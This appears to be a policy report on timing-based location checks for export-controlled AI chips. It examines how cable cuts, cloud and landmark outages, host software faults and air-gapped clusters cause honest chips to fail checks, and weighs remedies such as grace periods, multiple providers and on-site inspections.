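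Stergiopoulos then sorted 2,141 paths between Germany and Finland by how the traffic had moved. On 637 paths it went through different networks, and on 1,044 it took a different route inside the same network. On the other 460, more than a fifth of the total, it switched to another physical circuit between the same two routers. In those cases, traceroute would show a verifier the same list of routers as before, although the message may have travelled hundreds of kilometres farther.

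The West African cuts were worse. An underwater landslide off Côte d'Ivoire damaged four cables at once. Traffic moved to Google's Equiano cable and to a route across the Atlantic through Latin America and the United States (McLeod, 2024). Côte d'Ivoire had a near-total outage, although one cable to the country kept working. Local machines that were working properly could still have been unable to respond to a landmark abroad.

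Cloudflare's *Undersea cable failures cause Internet disruptions for multiple African countries* describes another way a machine can become unreachable. MainOne, which operates one of the damaged cables, apparently stopped announcing some of its internet addresses between 07:30 and 15:00 UTC, so other networks had no route to them.

The four West African cables also returned to service at different times. According to the Internet Society, SAT-3 was working again by 6 April, 23 days after the landslide. The estimate for MainOne was 5 to 16 May, 52 to 63 days after the landslide. Two data centres in the same city could therefore have recovered a month apart, depending on which cable their providers used.

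After the Red Sea cable cuts, Stergiopoulos found packet loss and an extra 100 ms of delay between France and India. He inferred that one path had switched from the Middle East to a route from Mumbai through the United States to Europe. Cloudflare's figure, quoted in Gulf News' *Red Sea cable chaos*, suggests a smaller effect, with up to 30% more delay between India and Europe. That would add about 40 ms to a path that normally takes 130 ms.

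Packet loss by itself rarely makes a check fail. If half of all exchanges failed independently, the chance of losing all 20 would be about one in a million, so a silent result requires an almost complete loss of contact.

All four rows in the table describe long international paths, and a verifier would normally choose a much closer landmark. A landmark in France could not rule out China for a chip in India, with or without a cable cut, because any circle centered on France that reaches India also reaches China. The table shows how far traffic can stray, but not how often a check using a nearby landmark would fail.

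### A data centre in Johor

Johor, in southern peninsular Malaysia, has a large cluster of data centres across a narrow strait from Singapore. Suppose a verifier times a chip there from two landmarks, one in Singapore and one in Jakarta, on the Indonesian island of Java. Messages can travel to Singapore through fibre along the causeway, but they have to cross the sea to reach Jakarta.

If China, excluding its outposts in the South China Sea, is the only forbidden territory, the nearest forbidden point is the southern tip of Hainan, about 1,970 km from Singapore and 2,725 km from Jakarta. This gives thresholds of 19.7 ms and 27.2 ms. The distances come from map coordinates, but the RTTs below are assumptions.

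Normally, the chip answers Singapore in 1 ms and Jakarta in 14 ms. It passes both checks, with 18.7 ms of slack for Singapore and 13.2 ms for Jakarta. Then an anchor cuts the cable that carries its traffic to Jakarta.

| Condition | RTT to Singapore (ms) | RTT to Jakarta (ms) | Distance bound from Jakarta (km) | Result from Jakarta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1 | 14 | 1,400 | Pass |
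| Traffic moves to a nearby cable, 300 km longer each way | 1 | 17 | 1,700 | Pass |
| The nearby cable fills up every evening, adding at least 12 ms | 1 | 29 | 2,900 | Fail, slow |
| Traffic goes through Hong Kong | 1 | 65 | 6,500 | Fail, slow |
| No route to Jakarta remains | 1 | None | None | Fail, silent |

The Hong Kong detour would fail the location check whatever the exact figures. The straight-line distances from Johor to Hong Kong and from Hong Kong to Jakarta total about 5,850 km, so the RTT is at least about 58 ms.

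The Singapore landmark still receives a reply in 1 ms during the cable cut. This shows that the chip is within 100 km of Singapore, so a slow reply to Jakarta is not suspicious. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 ms to reply to Singapore, and a cable cut could not shorten that time. The slow reply to Jakarta causes the operator a problem only if the verifier has no landmark in Singapore or the rules require a pass from every landmark.

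A cable cut matters only when the path to a useful landmark, meaning one whose check the chip can normally pass, crosses water. The most exposed sites are on islands and peninsulas with few cables and no landmark on their own side of the water. Daily Tribune's *Globe taps backup links after cable break* (2026) reported in October that the Philippine company Globe Telecom had lost some of its international bandwidth, was rerouting traffic and expected repairs to take a few weeks. A chip near Manila would probably have been unaffected if its landmark was also in Manila and their networks connected locally. If the chip's only useful landmark was overseas and their messages normally used the broken cable, the chip could have failed its location checks for weeks.

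### The Gulf

Traffic between nearby data centres may not travel over land. After the Red Sea cuts, Kentik's *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025) reported higher delays from Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and Google's in Doha to other cloud regions in the Gulf. Bahrain has a causeway to Saudi Arabia and Qatar has a land border with it, so overland paths were possible. The networks were probably sending at least some of this traffic by sea or exchanging it outside the region. A verifier should measure the path to a nearby landmark before relying on it.

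Gulf sites may also have very little slack. Abu Dhabi is roughly 230 km from the Iranian mainland, so if the rules forbid Iran as well as China, a chip in Abu Dhabi can have at most about 2.3 ms of slack, whichever landmark is used. The milder of the two Baltic cuts added more than twice that much delay.

The war that began in February 2026 put the region's cables at greater risk. The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026) describes five cables that run close together through the strait, so one incident could break several. The article draws on an analysis by FastNetMon, a company that sells network security software. FastNetMon says some of the region's cables were already congested because they were carrying traffic that damaged or unfinished cables could not.

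*The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (Maccioni, 2026) reported on 28 April that the war had so far not damaged the cables, although it had hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. In October, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), described Iranian plans to attack the cables and delay their repair.

Some of the wider alarm is exaggerated. *Fears of Middle East internet cuts over Iranian threat to undersea cables* (The National, 2026) reports the ICPC's statement that less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the strait and that the region also has land links. But cables through the strait can still carry a large share of Bahrain's or Kuwait's traffic. The article also reports a claim by Windward, a maritime data company, that Alcatel Submarine Networks had paused all its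 repair work in the region, which Alcatel had not confirmed. If several cables broke while repair ships were staying away, chips at their declared locations across the Gulf could fail their checks indefinitely.

### Excusing a region after a known fault

A verifier who knows that a cable has broken can stop treating failed checks in the affected area as suspicious until the cable is repaired. To do this fairly, the verifier needs to know which cable failed, when it failed and came back, and which sites depended on it, but public records contain only some of this information.

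Cloudflare publishes a list of verified internet disruptions, the Radar Outage Center. Cloudflare's *Cable cuts, storms, and DNS* (2026) counts more than 180 disruptions of all kinds in 2025. TeleGeography's database of cable faults includes only those that have been disclosed. The US Federal Communications Commission requires holders of submarine cable licences to report significant outages, but those licences are for cables that land in the United States, so the rule would not cover a cable between Singapore and Jakarta.

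The ITU's advisory body recommends that governments and industry share fault data in a standard form. Participation would be voluntary, and the data would leave out the operator, the cable's name and the exact location, so a report might identify only a fault in the North Atlantic. Omitting these details helps prevent sabotage and spares operators embarrassment, but a verifier could not use the data to decide whether to excuse a particular data centre's failed check.

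The start time of a fault can be uncertain. Microsoft dated the Red Sea disruption to 05:45 UTC on 6 September 2025, but Kentik saw most of the effects begin just after 22:30 UTC on 5 September. A verifier who relied on Microsoft's notice would have left seven hours of failed checks unexplained. Google's Doha site did not slow down until about 11:00 UTC on 6 September, more than 12 hours after most of the other effects began.

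It is also unclear when the disruption ended. Microsoft announced on 7 September that it had resolved the problem, according to *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (The Maritime Executive, 2025), but Kentik found connections on other clouds that stayed slow for days. The cable operators had made no public statement when Kentik wrote.

Independent measurements can fill some of these gaps. Bhatia (2025), in *Submarine cable cuts at Jeddah impact connectivity in the Indian subcontinent*, found no official announcement from Indian telecoms companies, but saw delay jump on several of their networks at 04:00 Indian time on 6 September (22:30 UTC on 5 September), which agrees with Kentik. A verifier that took regular measurements could date a fault in the same way without waiting for an announcement.

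Excusing failed location checks after a cable cut also helps smugglers. Suppose the verifier excuses an island's chips for 50 days after a cut, and on the second day somebody flies a shipment of them to Shanghai. The smuggled chips stop responding or respond slowly, like the chips still on the island, so they can run in China for about seven weeks before anyone investigates. The excuse only delays the alarm, because the smuggled chips will still fail their checks after the repair, but by then the company that bought them may no longer exist.

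At nearly any time, a cable fault somewhere would also provide an excuse for a failed location check. With 175 faults a year and the long-run average wait of 22.7 days, about 11 faults are waiting for a repair to begin on an average day. With the 2024 average wait of more than 50 days, at least 24 are. The Asia-Pacific region accounts for over 40% of repairs, so it would have between four and ten of these faults if its waits are typical. Some faults only weaken a cable, and many affect places with few AI chips. Still, a smuggler who can choose between several countries would not have to wait long for one of them to have a fault that could serve as an excuse.

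The verifier can reduce this drawback by excusing particular paths instead of whole countries. The Johor chip needs no excuse, because the verifier can still check it from Singapore. Some sites near a broken cable don't need one either. When a cable off Central Africa failed on 29 October 2026, Congo Telecom's backup links took over and its customers lost no service, according to Nigerian Tribune's *WACS Submarine Cable repairs enter critical phase*. Excusing all of Congo would have helped only smugglers.

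The verifier can also check whether a cable cut explains the size of a chip's delay. If the RTT rises by 50 ms for one chip after a cut but by 3 ms for every other machine in the data centre, the cut explains only 3 ms of that chip's delay. This test needs a reply, so it does not work on a site that has lost all contact. The verifier then has to choose between raising an alarm about every chip at the site and trusting them all until a ship repairs the cable.

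## Landmark outages and other faults on the verifier's side

When a chip does not respond to a check, the fault may be on the verifier's side. A landmark can lose power, its security certificate can expire, or the service that collects the results can crash. An honest chip then fails its check, and its owner can't fix it because the broken machine belongs to the verifier or a company the verifier pays.

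Faults on the verifier's side are easier to recognise than a routing change in another country. If a landmark in Osaka stops working, it loses contact with every chip it measures in the same minute, and the other landmarks can't reach it either. A verifier who notices this can record that no check took place, but an automatic rule that treats each chip separately will record hundreds of failed checks.

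### What can stop a check

In their IAPS report, Brass and Aarne expect landmarks to be standard off-the-shelf servers, preferably inside data centres. These servers fail for ordinary reasons, such as a power cut, a broken disk or a lost connection.

The chip also needs a way to find a landmark. In the unsigned IAPS outline, the first landmark the chip reaches brings in the others. If the chip knows only one address and that landmark is down, it can't start a check, even if four other landmarks in the same city are working. The outline therefore suggests giving the chip several addresses. If each landmark works 99% of the time and they fail independently, a chip with one address fails to start 1 in 100 checks, and a chip with three addresses fails to start 1 in a million.

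The chip and the landmark prove their identities to each other with digital certificates. Each certificate has an expiry date, after which the other side should reject it. If the verifier forgets to renew a landmark's certificate, no chip will accept the landmark after that date, even though it is still running and connected.

The landmarks may also send their measurements to a central server that decides whether the chip has passed. If that server goes down, a chip can answer five landmarks promptly and still have no recorded pass. The landmarks in the outline's design sign their distance estimates, so they could mostly avoid this failure by storing the estimates with the time of measurement and delivering them when the server comes back.

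### Why distant landmarks are poor backups

Suppose the Tokyo chip has only one nearby landmark, in Osaka, and it fails. A landmark in Los Angeles would still get a reply, but it could not clear the chip. Los Angeles is about 8,800 km from Tokyo and about 8,350 km from the north-eastern corner of China, so its threshold is 83.5 ms. A reply from Tokyo takes 88 ms even through perfectly straight fibre, so no improvement to the network would bring it under the threshold.

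Adding more landmarks far from the chip does not tighten the distance bound. Alpay and Alpay tested a rented Nvidia V100 chip with 167 landmarks, but the tightest bound was 298 km because the nearest reliable landmark was some distance away. For their B200 chip, in a region with more landmarks, a similar number of replies gave a bound of 79 km.

Brass and Aarne suggest several landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from most restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, a single landmark might cover only one large city or subregion. If China is the forbidden territory, a landmark in Chicago can easily replace a broken one in Dallas. The plan has the least redundancy near China, where a failure matters most, because a city there may have only one landmark.

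A second fault can also remove the backup. While a cable cut blocks Jakarta, the Johor chip depends on the Singapore landmark alone. If that landmark works 99% of the time, the chip will have no useful landmark for about five hours, on average, during a 20-day repair.

### Five landmarks, one provider

Suppose a city has five landmarks, each working 99% of the time, and a fast reply from a chip must reach at least three of them. If the verifier trusted every landmark completely, one fast reply would be enough to show where the chip is. Requiring three replies protects against a landmark that somebody has taken over. Sheng and colleagues likewise designed their method to work as long as most landmarks are honest.

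The check stops when three or more landmarks are down at once. There are ten ways to pick three out of five, so the chance of exactly three failures is:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098

Four or five failures add almost nothing, so the check stops about once in 100,000 attempts. For a chip that the verifier checks daily, that is once in about 280 years. The result depends heavily on how many replies the rules demand:

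| Landmarks that must answer, out of five | Checks stopped by independent failures |
|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two | 1 in 20 million |
| Three | 1 in 100,000 |
| Four | 1 in 1,000 |
| Five | 1 in 20 |

The 99% is an assumption, and real landmarks may do worse. In one run, Alpay and Alpay got times from only 30 of 48 measuring points, a response rate of 62.5%. At that rate, a three-out-of-five rule would stop more than a quarter of all checks. The other 18 points may have been working, though, because networks often give pings low priority or block them. Landmarks built for the purpose should respond far more often.

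The assumption that landmarks fail independently is more doubtful. If all five landmarks are on the same provider's servers in the same region, a regional outage stops every check. One eight-hour outage a year stops about one check in 1,100, more than 90 times as many as the independent failures do. Adding more landmarks with the same provider would not change this.

Under the three-out-of-five rule, the check can survive any single provider's outage only if no provider hosts more than two of the landmarks, so the verifier needs at least three providers. If a provider hosting two landmarks goes down, the other three must all work during the outage, which they do 97% of the time.

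The providers must also use separate infrastructure. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* quotes Scott Dawson, head of the payments company DECTA UK, who doubts that many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. Three landmarks rented from three companies could likewise share a building or an internet connection. Sheng and colleagues found that using landmarks on different internet providers and in different directions from the target improved precision and resistance to bad landmarks.

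### Recent cloud and network outages

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in Northern Virginia that lasted about 14.5 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began with DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Several programs automatically updated the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database service. One was running unusually late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. Engineers had to restore the records by hand.

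The database was reachable again within three hours, but by then the failure had spread to other services. Customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until the following afternoon, and sign-in and load balancers (which spread traffic over several machines) failed for part of that time. Servers already running stayed healthy, so a landmark on one of them would probably have kept working. But a verifier who stored results in the database could not have recorded a pass while it was down, and one who tried to start a replacement landmark would probably have failed.

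Some effects outlasted the outage. Machines in AWS's data warehouse service could not renew their credentials. When these expired, an automatic process tried to replace the machines but could not start the new servers it needed. AWS restored the last of the affected machines almost 14 hours after the main outage ended. Landmarks that depend on a central service for short-lived certificates could fail in the same way.

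AWS's health checks also failed healthy machines. New servers came into use before their network settings had arrived, so they alternately failed and passed checks. An automatic rule kept removing working equipment from service until engineers switched the rule off. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A location verifier could adopt a similar limit. For example, if 5% of a country's chips fail within an hour, the verifier could hold automatic penalties until a person has checked the landmarks.

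The AWS fault was mostly regional, but Cloudflare (2025) describes one that affected its entire network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions produced duplicate entries in a file used to detect bots. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic, causing that software to crash. Cloudflare sends this file to all its machines every few minutes, so the fault spread quickly. Core traffic failed for about three hours, and most users of Cloudflare's access-control service could not sign in. Service fully recovered at 17:06 UTC, nearly six hours after the outage began.

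A fault like that would take down landmarks in fifty countries if they all ran on one provider's network. A faulty update could do the same. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to set up the landmarks, so one company might send the same update to every server, whichever cloud hosts it. Updating only one landmark in each city at a time would limit the damage.

Cloudflare's staff at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on someone else's equipment, happened to fail at the same time. A verifier could easily make the same mistake when hundreds of chips stop responding. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes that year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems.

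Such outages are common worldwide but rare in any one place. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four large providers between January and 10 November 2026. AWS's list of its major events since 2011 includes only two in Tokyo, in 2019 and 2021, and one in Seoul, in 2018. Assuming one eight-hour outage a year in the same city may therefore be too pessimistic. But even one every five years would stop about one check in 5,500, about 18 times as many as the independent failures.

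Providers divide their regions into "availability zones" so that a local fault does not take down a whole region. This worked only partly in 2026. On 20 October a power problem hit one of Google Cloud's three London zones for about eight hours, and CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) counts 38 affected services. Landmarks in the other two zones would probably have kept running. In May, however, voltage fluctuations from lightning affected the cooling at Microsoft's West US 2 region and forced shutdowns across two zones in a 22-hour outage.

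An outage can also stop an operator from explaining a failed check. AWS customers could not open or update support cases for almost three hours in October 2025, and a Microsoft outage disrupted email worldwide for about a day in November 2026. A verifier that sets a deadline for explanations should extend it if the channel for sending them is down.

### How many landmarks, and at what cost

Brass and Aarne think several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world. They very tentatively estimate that each server would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run. At those prices, forty landmarks would cost $60,000–120,000 to set up and $80,000–260,000 a year to run.

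That number provides coverage but few spares. Putting five landmarks in each of the forty places would bring the total to 200 and cost $1.5–4.5 million over the first three years, more than Brass and Aarne's estimate of under $1 million for the whole system over several years. The real increase would be smaller, because only places near forbidden territory need five. Brass and Aarne also note that several sites in each city would make it harder to fake a location, so the extra servers would improve both security and reliability.

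Other estimates are higher. AI Frontiers says that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. The IAPS outline cites a study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald put the annual cost of a network at $2.5–12.5 million. They cite Brass and Aarne for this figure, but several dozen servers at Brass and Aarne's rates would cost far less.

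Cost is a weak reason to leave a city with a single landmark, because even the highest figure is small compared with the value of the chips. Spread over the 100,000 chips that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already covers, $12.5 million a year is $125 per chip. AI Frontiers mentions a smuggling case in which more than 8,000 chips were worth $300 million, or up to $37,500 each.

Renting servers from cloud providers, as both AI Frontiers and the IAPS outline suggest, keeps the cost down. It also exposes the landmarks to those providers' outages, so the verifier should spend some of the savings on using several providers.

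### Wrong records and stale calibration

A landmark can also keep working but give misleading results. Suppose a provider moves the Osaka landmark to Fukuoka and nobody updates the record. Fukuoka is about 880 km from Tokyo, so if the path is as indirect as the one from Osaka, the Tokyo chip's RTT rises from 7.0 to about 15 ms. The verifier still draws the circle around Osaka and applies the 9.6 ms threshold, so the chip fails. This looks like a longer route to the chip, but a sudden drop in RTT for chips near Fukuoka suggests that the landmark has moved.

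When Alpay and Alpay located their B200 chip, one of the 169 RIPE Atlas devices that responded had a wrong registered location. It was registered far away but reported an RTT of less than a millisecond. Taken literally, the measurements placed the chip both within 100 km of that distant location and near its claimed data centre. No point on Earth is both, so a rule that requires the chip to be inside every circle would have failed it.

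They looked instead for the location that agreed with the most circles and discarded the one device that did not fit. This works well when 168 devices agree. If a city has two landmarks and their measurements conflict, the verifier can't tell which is wrong without other evidence. They caught one error in 169 devices, but there may have been more, because a record that is wrong by 50 km may never produce an impossible result.

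Landmarks can check each other's records by timing messages among themselves. If a reply arrives faster than light could cover the recorded distance, a record must be wrong, but a slow reply doesn't show whether the records are right or wrong.

The IAPS outline uses distances calibrated on delays between landmarks. This introduces another error, which builds up as the network changes unless the distances are updated regularly. The fixed 100 km rule doesn't have this problem, because the speed of light in fibre does not change.

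Suppose the calibration for Osaka allows 60 km per millisecond of RTT. The Tokyo chip's RTT of 7.0 ms then gives a distance of 420 km, which just includes Tokyo, about 400 km away. Later, a more direct cable opens and the RTT drops to 5.0 ms. The old calibration now gives 300 km, so the circle no longer reaches Tokyo and the chip fails a check of its registered location. If the network becomes slower instead, the old calibration makes the circle too large, and the circle may eventually reach forbidden territory.

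Either error affects many chips at once. Before treating a group of failures as suspicious, the verifier should remeasure the delays between landmarks and compare them with those used for calibration.

### When the chip enforces the result

A landmark outage need not interrupt anyone's work if a failed check only produces a report, but it can if the chip restricts itself when it can't confirm its location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called FlexHEG that could impose such a restriction. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which can inspect everything that enters or leaves the chip and stop the chip from operating.

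This processor could, for example, enforce a location restriction. The device pings a trusted landmark and enters a restricted mode if it can't confirm that it is in a permitted place. An outage at the verifier could stop honest customers' work across a whole region. Even someone who understands the problem may be unable to help until a landmark is working again.

Letting a chip run until it receives an order to stop would be safer for customers, but the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the order. Petrie and colleagues make this point about operating licences, digital permits that expire unless an authority renews them. They argue that withholding a renewal is the only reliable way to switch a device off remotely. The same reasoning applies to location, so a restriction that a smuggler can't block will also stop the chip when a landmark fails.

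Their main worry is deliberate abuse. Whoever controls the landmarks decides which locations count as permitted, and could shut down a particular customer by ignoring its pings. They propose several safeguards, which differ in how much they would help in an accidental outage:

- Anonymous pings would prevent a landmark from singling out one device. They do nothing against an outage, because a broken landmark ignores everyone.
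- Devices could trust landmarks run by several different states. This would help in an outage if the landmarks are near the chip and don't share a provider. A Japanese and an American landmark on the same cloud in Tokyo could fail together.
- A "baseline ruleset" would always allow some work, such as computing on small clusters, running approved AI models or running common simulations. This would let many customers continue during an outage, but a company training a large new model would probably have to stop.

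Petrie and colleagues note that it would be hard to force users to update the baseline, so a loophole in the permitted work could be permanent.

A grace period would deal with most outages more directly. A chip that checks its location every hour and may run normally for 24 hours after its last pass would have kept working through an outage as long as the one at AWS. With a six-hour grace period, it would have stopped for nine or ten hours. The chip would need a trustworthy clock to measure the time since its last pass, as Brass and Aarne point out.

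A milder penalty would also limit the harm. Brass and Aarne mention slowing the connections between chips while the owner explains, which would hamper large training runs but leave each chip usable. Under the IAPS outline, chips would not throttle or disable themselves until thorough tests had shown that the verification system is accurate and secure. Those tests should include switching off the landmarks in one city and counting how many compliant chips stop.

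## Air-gapped, intermittently connected and switched-off clusters

If a chip does not respond, the verifier has no round-trip time (RTT) and cannot draw the circle that would bound the chip's location. A chip in an isolated cluster in Tokyo and a smuggled chip in Shanghai with its network cable unplugged therefore leave the same record.

When a chip cannot be reached, the verifier may still have a record of the chip passing an earlier check. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an IEEE Spectrum article, compares location checks on chips to Apple's Find My. Find My can show a phone's last recorded position when the phone is off, and the last check a chip passed serves the same purpose.

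A passed check goes out of date quickly, though. If the Tokyo chip last answered Osaka in 7.0 ms, it was within 700 km of Osaka. The nearest point in China is 957 km from Osaka, so the chip was at least 257 km from China, a distance a jet covers in 17 minutes. In practice a smuggler also has to unbolt the server, get it through two airports and install it again, which probably takes at least a day. A silence of a few hours is therefore weak evidence of a move, but after a week the last pass is little guide to where the chip is.

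### Why honest chips go silent

The durations in this table are rough estimates.

| Cause | Usual length of the silence | What goes silent together |
|---|---|---|
| Restart or software update | Minutes to hours | One server or many |
| Power cut or planned maintenance | Hours to a few days | A room or a whole site |
| Changed firewall rule | Until somebody notices | A whole site |
| Repair | Days to weeks | One chip or server |
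| Shipping and installation | Weeks to months | A shipment |
| Storage | Weeks to a year or more | A warehouse |
| Part-time link | Hours to weeks, repeatedly | A whole site |
| Air gap | Years | A whole cluster |
| Retirement | Permanent | A rack or more |

Operators build air-gapped clusters to prevent leaks and keep out attackers. A defence ministry may use one for secret material, a hospital group for patient records, and a company for unreleased designs. Such a cluster can work normally for years without sending any messages to the outside world, and repairs won't change this because the operator intends it.

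Firewalls cause a milder version of the problem. Many data centres let their machines open outgoing connections only to a short list of approved addresses. If the verifier replaces a landmark and its address changes, chips behind such a firewall can't reach it until somebody adds the new address to the list. This takes one changed line in a settings file, but someone first has to find out that the change is needed.

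Some sites are online only part of the time, for example because they rent satellite capacity by the hour, so a check at a random moment will often come while they are offline. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS periodically ask exporters or chip users to start a check themselves. This suits these sites as long as the deadline gives them time to reconnect.

Broken chips are a small but steady source of missed responses. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 chips, so the same rate would mean about 450 replacements a year, or more than one a day. A broken chip stops responding to location checks, and its replacement starts responding from a place where the verifier may not expect it.

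Chips in warehouses can form a much larger group that does not respond to timing checks. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips, six times the number under Fleet Intelligence, were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. A timing check cannot show whether those chips are still in their boxes.

Smugglers can exploit the time before a chip first connects, because a verifier can't notice a gap in a chip's record of passed checks if the chip has never passed one. El Español reports that on 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. If the accusation is true, a timing check could at most have shown that the servers never reported from either country. To notice that they were missing, the verifier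 would need to set a deadline for each new chip's first contact.

Retired chips stop responding to location checks permanently, though many of them still work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes Maarten Bron of Keysight, an electronics testing company, who counts decommissioning as part of the supply chain. A retired rack is easy to resell because its owner has a good explanation for why it no longer responds.

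### Faults in the host machine

Even at a site with a good connection, a chip depends on the machine around it. Before its release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described Nvidia's location feature as optional software that customers would install themselves. It relies on confidential computing, a set of security functions that protect data while the chip works on it and let the chip prove its identity. Software of this kind can fail in several ways while the chip itself works normally:

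- The program that handles the check can crash, or an administrator can forget to reinstall it after wiping the machine. The landmark's challenge then never reaches the chip.
- The driver, through which the operating system controls the chip, can change in an update that the location program does not yet support.
- A customer might turn off the chip's security mode because some other program doesn't work with it. If the location check needs that mode, the chip can no longer take part.
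- A proxy, a machine that makes outside connections on behalf of the others, might drop the challenge because it handles only web traffic. Some proxies also open encrypted messages to scan them, and substitute their own certificate for the landmark's. The location program should then refuse to continue.

A chip can also seem silent when it has replied. Alpay and Alpay explain that Nvidia's confidential computing includes signed measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration. If the verifier accepts only the versions on its list, it will discard the reply from a machine that has just installed a version not yet listed. If the verifier then records only "no valid reply", the operator can't distinguish this case from a chip that never replied.

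The location program could send an error message, such as "driver not supported", whenever it can't complete a check. An honest operator could use the message to work out what to repair, but it would prove nothing about location, because a smuggler could send it from anywhere.

Nvidia plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for specialised cloud providers abroad, which should reduce the number of chips that don't report because nobody installed the software. The requirement does little for air-gapped clusters, the hardest cases, because these providers sell computing over the internet and few of their clusters can be air-gapped. According to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte*, Nvidia also plans to keep checking in person that chips have stayed at their approved sites.

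A dishonest operator can also cause any of these faults deliberately, and from outside, a refusal to run the test looks like a crash. Alpay and Alpay note that a host with physical control of the machine can cut the power, refuse to run the test or avoid the services the test uses.

### Inspecting a site that never connects

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the main ways of checking a chip's location. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria (Feldgoise, interviewed in Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

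In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. This strongly supports using timing checks at connected sites, but not at air-gapped clusters, where a timing check from outside finds nothing. Under the CSET criteria, physical inspection is the only method left for those clusters.

The Chip Security Act would accept on-site audits as an alternative, which the campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* presents as protection for air-gapped data centres. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records. The size of the sample matters. Suppose the operator of a large site has secretly sold 10% of its chips, and the inspectors ask to see 22 chips chosen at random from the list. The chance that at least one of them is missing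 is:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

If the operator has sold only 1% of its chips, the same sample would detect the sale about 20% of the time, and the inspectors would need to ask for roughly 230 chips to bring the chance of detection back to 90%.

Serial numbers are easy to fake. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly put serial-number stickers on dummy servers standing in for real ones already on their way to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. To guard against faked serial numbers, inspectors can have a chip sign a random number with its secret key. They can do this without connecting anything to the cluster, because a staff member can type in the inspector's number and the screen can display the signature as a code for the inspector to photograph.

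Audits are also less useful if a company knows when to expect them. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed refers to "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording does not require random or short-notice visits, so a dishonest company could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical point is sound. Timing checks can cover the months between visits at a connected site, but not at an air-gapped one, where chips could run elsewhere for most of the year and return in time for a visit on a known date.

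An inspector also needs a reliable list of what should be on site. According to Avellar and Grunewald, data centres with Data Center Validated End-User status, a special authorisation, had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS abolished this status in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The same rule requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS could restore the inventory duty for air-gapped sites by making it a condition of those licences.

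A visit costs little compared with the value of the chips. If a visit costs $20,000, which is a guess, and the site has 1,000 chips worth $37,500 each, the visit costs about 0.05% of the chips' value. A shortage of inspectors is a bigger constraint than money. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS has little capacity for inspections and suggest accrediting private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

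Avellar and Grunewald also propose two cheaper substitutes. One is a video tour, in which an auditor directs staff around the site and asks them to open particular racks or hold up a code to show that the picture is live. The camera can have its own connection, so the cluster stays isolated. But a defence site would probably refuse to send live pictures of its server room, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate a convincing false feed.

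The other substitute is to have owners send in chips for inspection. BIS would choose serial numbers at random, and the owner would have to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, but the CSET team found mail-in inspections not secure enough.

The deadline supports CSET's doubts. A flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about five or six hours, so a well-organised smuggler could probably return one chip in time and post it locally. Returning 22 at once would be much harder, so requesting a batch would give stronger evidence than requesting a single chip. The method leaves the air gap intact, but some secure sites do not release hardware that has processed secret data.

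### Connection windows and notice of downtime

A cluster could connect for its location check at agreed times, such as for an hour on the first Monday of each month. This would be almost no burden for a site with a part-time link. At an air-gapped site, it would briefly break the air gap, and an hour is more than enough time for malware to get in or data to leak out.

The operator could reduce the risk by connecting one server at a time. Staff would take each server off the cluster's network, erase its storage, attach it to a separate line for the check and then put it back. A cluster of 1,000 chips, with eight per server, has 125 servers. If each server is away for an hour a month, the cluster loses about 0.14% of its computing time. The labour probably costs more than the lost computing time, and a strict security officer would still object to returning a machine to the cluster after it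 had been online.

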